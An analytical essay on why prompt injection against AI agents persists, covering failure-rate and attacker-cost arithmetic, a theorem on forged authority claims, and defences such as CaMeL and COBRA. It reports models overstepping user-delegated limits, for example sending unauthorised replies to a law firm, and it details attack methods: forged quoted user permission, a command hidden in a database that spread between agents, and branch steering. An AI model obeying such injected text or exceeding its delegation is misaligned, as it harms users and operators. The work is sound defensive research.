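By December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI had both conceded that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI compared the problem to online scams and social engineering, in which criminals trick people into giving away money or access. People still use email despite scams because filters, warnings and bank checks keep the losses tolerable.

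The comparison explains OpenAI's aim, but it is imperfect because scam victims differ and a scammer has to fool each one separately, while every copy of a model has the same weights. A phrasing that works on one assistant therefore has a good chance of working on others with similar instructions and tools, at least until the developer fixes the problem.

Neither organisation stated what failure rate would be low enough, so the question has had to be settled case by case. Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July 2026, after the US government's order over a jailbreak, with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The classifier isn't alignment training, but Willison's objection applies to it too. If it blocks exactly 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent,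 someone who tries the technique 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, unless Anthropic notices the failed attempts and stops them.

In a public challenge in 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Willison called this surprising and wrote that the developers' training does appear to make such attacks much harder. He still advised against deploying a system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failures don't rule out success by a more sophisticated attacker.

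Even if all 6,000 attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a success rate of up to 0.05%, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on direct injections. The contestants also averaged only three attempts each, so the challenge mostly tested resistance to many casual attackers rather than to a persistent one.

Some of OpenAI's own tests come closer to simulating a persistent attacker. In September 2026 it launched agents called dots, which run continuously on GPT-6 Astra and read incoming email. In 100 simulated runs, each agent received 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks written by a version of GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In another test, GPT-Red had information about the agent's tools and the agent's policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, and it revised its email after each failure. It failed in all 100 campaigns, which included 2,638 attempts.

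If the 16,600 emails were independent trials, the true rate would be below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. If the agent's behaviour within a run is strongly correlated, the test is closer to 100 independent trials, and the bound is about 3%. The campaigns give the same 3% bound on the chance that this attacker succeeds within about 26 attempts.

OpenAI deployed dots while it was still fixing known vulnerabilities. It explained that attacks typically needed a lot of preparation, along with either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several channels, and were often hard to reproduce. The practical argument for accepting a low failure rate is that the remaining attacks take too much effort and work too unreliably to be worth most attackers' time.

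### What the attacker has to pay

The strength of that case depends on detection. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability p, and that with probability d the operator instead notices it and blocks the attacker for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one of these things happens succeeds with probability

p / (p + d).

The table uses three of OpenAI's measured rates for p and sets d at 1% for illustration.

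| Success per attempt | 1,000 independent attempts, no detection | Unlimited attempts, 1% chance of a block each time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.77% | Over 99.9% | 79% |
| 0.21% | 88% | 17% |
| 0.05% | 39% | 5% |

A lower failure rate only delays a patient attacker unless some attempts are detected, in which case it permanently lowers the attacker's chance of success, even when most attempts go unnoticed. A model that fails 0.05% of the time could therefore be secure enough in one product and not in another, depending on what the surrounding software does about failed attempts.

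Blocking works best against jailbreaks, because the attacker is a user with an account. OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help with biology or computer attacks. The sender of a malicious email needs no account with OpenAI and can switch to a new address. In the example with p at 0.05% and d at 1%, the attacker would lose about 20 addresses for each success, which matters little if addresses are free. Limits on volume can also hurt the defender. During Irarrázaval's challenge, so many emails arrived that Google suspended an account. Processing them cost $500, about eight cents per attempt.

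An attacker can also practise out of the operator's sight, for example by paying for access to the same model and building a similar assistant. How much this helps depends on how often attacks that work on the practice assistant also work on the victim's. Yin and colleagues trained an attacker that broke GPT-6-Luna in 47.3% of cases within ten attempts, even though it hadn't trained against that model. If attacks carry over that well to assistants with unfamiliar tools and instructions, limiting attempts against the victim won't achieve much, because the attacker will have made most of the failed attempts elsewhere.

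The computing power needed to find an attack in the first place is harder to estimate. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on an older Nvidia processor, searching for jailbreaks that would work across many requests to GPT-5.6. For Astra, one part of the automated testing used about 200,000 hours, counting only the computing done by the model under attack. These searches found jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to block. Its testers could read Astra's reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards, so an outsider would presumably need more computing power to find the same jailbreaks. But OpenAI was trying to find as many jailbreaks as it could, and an attacker needs only one, so the total is less informative than the average computing time per working jailbreak for someone without inside access.

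That cost matters in relation to what a successful attack earns. If a success is worth G to the attacker and each attempt costs c, repeated attempts pay off on average when

pG > c.

In one of OpenAI's experiments, GPT-Red got an AI agent that ran an office vending machine to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents. If a successful attack gains about $100, an attacker could justify spending up to $3.77 per attempt at a success rate of 3.77%, but only 21 cents at a rate of 0.21%. Training that lowered the rate this much could deter a thief who pays a dollar per attempt, but not one who can send emails for almost nothing. Someone who values a company's secrets at $1 million could justify spending $500 per attempt even at a success rate of 0.05%.

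The victim's loss may also be far greater than the attacker's gain. Someone who deletes a hospital's records out of malice earns nothing, so making the attack unprofitable doesn't deter them.

An operator deciding whether a given failure rate is low enough for a particular use would need to know how the best available attacker's success rate grows with the number of attempts, how much time and money an outsider needs to find a working attack, and how many assistants that attack works on before someone notices and fixes it. The system cards now give some information about the first, mostly for 15 attempts or for attackers the companies built themselves. Data on the other two would do more to settle the dispute than a more precise average failure rate.

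## When the attacker changes the facts and not the wording

Suppose an assistant handles a company's travel refunds, and an email asks for one with the line "this request has been approved by the department head". The assistant should pay only if the head did approve it. An honest email and a fraudulent one can match word for word, so a model that sees only the email has to treat them alike. Training against rephrasing doesn't help here, because it teaches a model to ignore differences in wording between texts that mean the same thing, and these two emails differ only in whether the claim of approval is true.

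The example comes from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, where Sahar Abdelnabi and Eugene Bagdasarian argue that prompt injection is becoming more a problem of judgement than of separating instructions from data. A defence that stops the assistant from acting on anything in the email also stops it from acting on a genuine approval.

### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their analysis on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. According to this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its context. A doctor may pass a diagnosis to a specialist, for example, but not to the patient's employer. Each norm has five parameters:

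- the sender
- the receiver
- the subject, meaning the person whose information or interests are at stake
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition that permits the flow, such as consent

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same parameters to an assistant's actions. In the refund example, the transmission principle is that the department head must approve the payment, and a forged approval makes this condition look met. A fake system message misrepresents the sender. Many attacks that look different therefore have the same structure, because each gives a parameter a false value that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

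An assistant that gets all five parameters right still has to judge whether the action is justified, and an attacker can exploit that judgement too. For example, the attacker might send an email claiming that an important client will leave unless someone confirms a meeting today. The theory doesn't determine which norm is correct, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that reasonable people disagree about some norms.

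### The theorem

Their theorem concerns an assistant that has to decide whether to take an action a without knowing the full state of the world, w. What the assistant does know is its observation,

O(w) = (z(w), u(w)),

where z(w) is the evidence it has verified and u(w) is everything else, such as unconfirmed claims in emails. The observation includes the conversation, the assistant's memory and all tool outputs. Let π(o, a) be the probability that the assistant takes action a when its observation is o.

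Now take two states of the world. In w⁺ the action is appropriate. In w⁻ an attacker has produced the same appearance and the action is inappropriate. If O(w⁺) = O(w⁻), then

π(O(w⁻), a) + [1 − π(O(w⁺), a)] = 1.

The first term is the chance of carrying out the attack, and the second is the chance of blocking the legitimate action. The proof takes two lines:

1. The observations are equal, so the assistant acts with the same probability p in both states.
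2. The two terms are therefore p and 1 − p, which sum to 1.

At least one of the two error rates must then be 50% or more, and again training can't change their sum. This extends the earlier same-input argument from who wrote a text to whether the text is true. Perfect role tags don't help here, because both emails arrive with the same, correct tag.

The theorem applies only if such a pair of states exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't proved that one exists in every deployment. If the assistant can reliably check whether the head approved the refund, the two observations differ and the theorem no longer covers that pair. They argue informally that attackers can invent an open-ended range of situations, while each check covers only some of them. This is plausible for a general-purpose assistant, but less so for one that only pays refunds, because the operator could list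 the few claims that matter and require a check for each. The abstract's statement that an adversary can "always" construct a suitable context is therefore stronger than the theorem.

### A hundred refund requests

Suppose 100 requests cite the head's approval, but five are forged and the assistant can't tell which. If it pays each request with probability p, it will on average pay 5p forged requests and block 95(1 − p) genuine ones.

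| p | Forged requests paid | Genuine requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 85.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 95 |

The best choice depends on what the errors cost. If each forged payment costs L and each blocked refund costs B, the expected total is 5pL + 95(1 − p)B. This is linear in p, so the total is lowest when p is 0 or 1. The company should pay every request if L is less than 19B and otherwise pay none. If a forged payment costs $200 and a blocked refund costs $20 in staff time, paying every request costs $1,000 and paying none costs $1,900.

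That calculation assumes that the number of forgeries stays the same. If people learn that the assistant pays every claim, more of them will forge one. With 50 forgeries among the same 95 genuine requests, paying everyone would cost $10,000.

A check that covers only some approvals can still help a lot. Suppose 80 of the 95 genuine approvals carry a digital signature that no forger can produce. The assistant can pay those 80 refunds, which leaves 15 genuine approvals and five forged ones that it can't tell apart. Refusing all 20 then blocks 15 genuine refunds instead of 95.

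### Emails that claim permission

To test how models handle claims of authority, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair were nearly identical except for one clause. One version claimed permission, such as a company policy allowing the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other made an ordinary request, such as saying that an automated reply would be fine.

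Two injection classifiers from Meta performed near chance on the emails, with an AUROC of 0.43 for Prompt Guard and 0.59 for Prompt Guard 2. Both look for text that reads like an attack, and these emails contained none of the usual phrases. But the test only measured whether a classifier could tell emails that claim authority from emails that don't. A classifier trained for that purpose might do well and still be unable to tell a true claim from a false one.

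They then tested Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign-70B, a version of it trained to resist injected commands. The user had asked the model either to summarise some emails or to reply to them. The table shows how often each model sent a reply.

| User asked for | Email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| A summary | Ordinary request | 49.8% | 85.1% |
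| Replies | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| Replies | Ordinary request | 97.3% | 99.7% |

When the user wanted only a summary, SecAlign, which had the extra training, sent far more unauthorised replies than Llama. The claim of authority made little difference, adding 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign. Both models failed mostly by exceeding an instruction they could read, so the theorem doesn't explain these failures. The result shows that a model can learn to resist one kind of attack without learning the limits of what the user has permitted. It covers only one pair of models, so it doesn't show that other training would have the same effect.

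The system prompt also affected these rates. It described the assistant as an autonomous agent that should send an email whenever this was appropriate, judging by the user's instructions, verified policies and common norms of communication. It also told the assistant to use the email tool without asking the user. A model could reasonably conclude that common norms allow a short confirmation to a colleague. The instructions for generating the emails and their expected answers were based on a stricter prompt, under which the assistant does only what the user has explicitly asked. The tested models never received that rule, so some of the replies counted as violations were arguably permitted. Both models had the same prompt, so the comparison between them is still valid, but a stricter prompt would probably have lowered both rates.

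On 4,300 ordinary injections that people had written for a public challenge, neither model sent any email. The researchers had also asked the models to flag suspicious content, and the extra training seems to have made SecAlign worse at this. It flagged only 54.6% of the injections, while Llama flagged 89.8%.

### Forging the user's own words

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested an attacker that could revise its emails. They picked 150 scenarios in which the user had not authorised the assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to send a reply. The original emails got it to reply in one scenario (0.67%). A second copy of Sonnet then rewrote the emails in response to feedback, in three separate series of up to 15 attempts per scenario, and succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. The attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases, so most of the improvement came from a better strategy rather than repeated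 attempts.

The most common strategy was to quote a forged earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. In one recorded case, Sonnet recognised that the claim in the original email came from a third party and refused to act on it. Sonnet sent the reply once the claim appeared in a message supposedly written by the user. Of the best emails, 92.6% also worked on Gemini 3 Pro without further changes, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4.

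The theorem applies to part of this result, because the user might really have written the quoted message and the model can't tell from the email alone. But a model could learn to treat any permission quoted in someone else's email as unconfirmed. It would then resist this strategy, though it also wouldn't act on genuine quoted permissions until the user confirmed them. An assistant that could search the user's sent mail could also look for the original message.

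The assistant in the experiment had no way to check what it read, since its only tool sent email and its prompt included an instruction not to ask. In the recorded case, Sonnet responded to the first forged quotation by offering to send the reply if the user wanted, which would have been reasonable with a user present. The attacker needed two more revisions before Sonnet sent the email unprompted. The 96.7% therefore measures how easily an attacker can deceive an agent that has no means of checking. It also counts any use of the email tool as a success, including a routine note confirming attendance at a training course, so it doesn't show that the same trick would extract a company's secrets.

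In another version, the attacker had to rely on arguments, such as the harm a delay would cause, and could not claim permission. These attacks rarely worked on Sonnet but succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2, even though the system prompt now told the assistant to check with the user when in doubt. The attacker sometimes broke this rule and invented permission, so the researchers treat that figure as illustrative. Still, the large difference between the two models suggests that resistance to this kind of pressure is not fixed.

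### Limits the user has stated

Models can also exceed their authority when nobody is lying to them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email makes two requests, only one of which the user has delegated. In one, the user is a company's lawyer who has delegated only routine tracking and internal scheduling. A paralegal asks the assistant to update a case's status and to tell an outside law firm that the company accepts a contract clause.

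The table shows how often each model sent the unauthorised outside message. The last column shows the results when the user had added that external communication needed their approval.

| Model | No explicit limit | Explicit limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |

One sentence from the user reduced the observed failures to zero in two of the three models. Each model was tested on 100 scenarios, so the true failure rate for these two could still be as high as about 3%, and no attacker was trying to get around the limit. Better training could plausibly help the third model too, because the conversation contained all the information the models needed.

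Examples of what the user has delegated can also help. In 300 other scenarios, a user let the assistant handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague then asked for something else. With no earlier requests in the history, Sonnet carried out the unauthorised request 29.9% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After one to ten permitted requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%, and the models still completed more than 90% of permitted requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who shapes the early part of such a history could use it to broaden what the assistant treats as allowed by the user.

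One proposal is to train the model on pairs of scenarios that look alike but differ in what the user has delegated. This should help when the difference appears in the model's input. It doesn't appear there in the case of the forged refund approval, so someone has to supply more evidence.

### Checking the claim

The assistant could look up the approval in the company's expense system, verify a digital signature or ask someone. Each of these changes what the assistant observes, as the theorem requires.

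A valid signature shows that someone with the department head's key signed a particular text. That text has to include the details of the request, or an attacker could attach an old approval to a new refund. Even then, someone may have stolen the key or deceived the head. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) points out that controls based on trusted sources can fail against insiders and mislabeled sources. It also describes how an assistant can copy an instruction from an untrusted document into its long-term memory and later read it back as trusted guidance. The assistant therefore has to store each claim with a record of where it came from.

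Asking the user works if the user knows the answer or can find out, but it takes up their time. In the refund example, the assistant would interrupt someone 100 times if it asked about every request, and 20 times if it asked only about those without a signature. People who approve many requests in a row may stop reading them. Chang and colleagues add that human review depends on what the screen shows, because a web page can contain text that the assistant receives but the browser doesn't display.

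Checks are harder to apply when the user leaves the whole decision to outside text. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks by how much the user had left open. With no defence, a fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user had told the assistant to follow whatever instructions it found in some outside text, such as an online to-do list. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% on the two more specific kinds of task.

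The researchers then added PIGuard, a filter that blocked this fixed attack completely. An adaptive attacker still succeeded on 54.2% of the open-ended tasks, compared with 17.3% of the tasks the user had fully specified. If the user has asked the assistant to follow a list, the attacker's command can look like another item on it.

### Plans that untrusted text cannot change

Other designs limit what a deceived model can do. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system with two language models. A planning model sees the user's request and trusted tool descriptions, and writes a program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts whatever the program needs, but it can't call tools. A separate interpreter runs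 the program, tracks where each value came from, and can enforce policies, such as a ban on sending private data to people who aren't entitled to see it.

CaMeL's design guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning that the assistant's tool calls always follow a plan written before either model has read any untrusted text. An injected command can't add a step to the plan, however the attacker words it. Training hasn't provided a guarantee against this kind of attack, although CaMeL's guarantee applies only to the system's actions and not to the model's judgement.

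An assistant protected by CaMeL completes fewer tasks. On 112 industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks that several agents worked on together, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because a tool's result showed that the task needed an extra step that the plan didn't include. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL gave the best overall protection of ten defences, but that it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models.

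The guarantee can fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and hid a command in a database of job applicants. The first two agents handled the command as data, but the coordinating agent included it in a message to the third. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

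The researchers fixed this by making agents pass such data through a separate channel. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and 0% with the separate channel. GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks even without CaMeL, so the benchmark shows little about how much the design helps the strongest models.

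*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) loosens the separation so that the acting model can learn something from untrusted text. The quarantined model may pass on only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, which are too limited to contain a new command. In a shopping assistant, the quarantined model scores each product review for how strongly it supports the product and for how relevant it is.

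| Task | Completed without defence | Completed with defence | Attacks succeed without defence | Attacks succeed with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two assistants performed no worse, presumably because scores and time slots contain most of what they need. A bug report is harder to reduce to such values, and the bug-fixing assistant completed about a third fewer tasks.

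### A forged approval inside a secure plan

Neither design can verify that the department head approved the refund. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay every refund that the head has approved. A CaMeL plan must then include a branch that pays if the quarantined model outputs an approval. A forged email can trigger this branch, though it can't add a new action. In the design by Jacob and colleagues, the approval would be a single true-or-false value, which a forged email would set to true just as a genuine one would. They acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception and treat it as a separate problem.

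The operator could remove the payment branch, but then the assistant would also refuse every genuine approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise this objection to isolating the assistant from outside text, and they are right when the system cannot check the claim. The same tradeoff also applies to a trained model with the same evidence, because the theorem covers any policy.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, so a plan has to allow for many things that might appear. Their plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks, which gives an attacker more to choose from. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could send the agent to a malicious website. The adapted system retained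 at most 57% of frontier models' performance on a standard set of computer tasks.

A fixed plan offers little protection if the harmful action is already in it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested this system on 74 attacks, most of them designed to exploit actions already in the plan. The attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time, compared with 90.5% against an ordinary agent with no separation.

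COBRA, Zingrillo and colleagues' own design, limits which websites and tools the agent may use on each branch, and what values it may submit, before the agent reads anything untrusted. None of 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, and it retained 97% of its usefulness on tasks without an attack. If permission for an action depends on something that only untrusted text could establish, COBRA asks the user before it starts. The researchers note that its checks don't establish whether the condition for a branch is true.

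For the refund assistant, such limits could restrict payments to employees' registered accounts and to $500 each. A forged approval would still get through if nobody checked it, but the loss would be at most $500. COBRA doesn't limit how many permitted requests an agent can make, so the company would also need a cap on the total.
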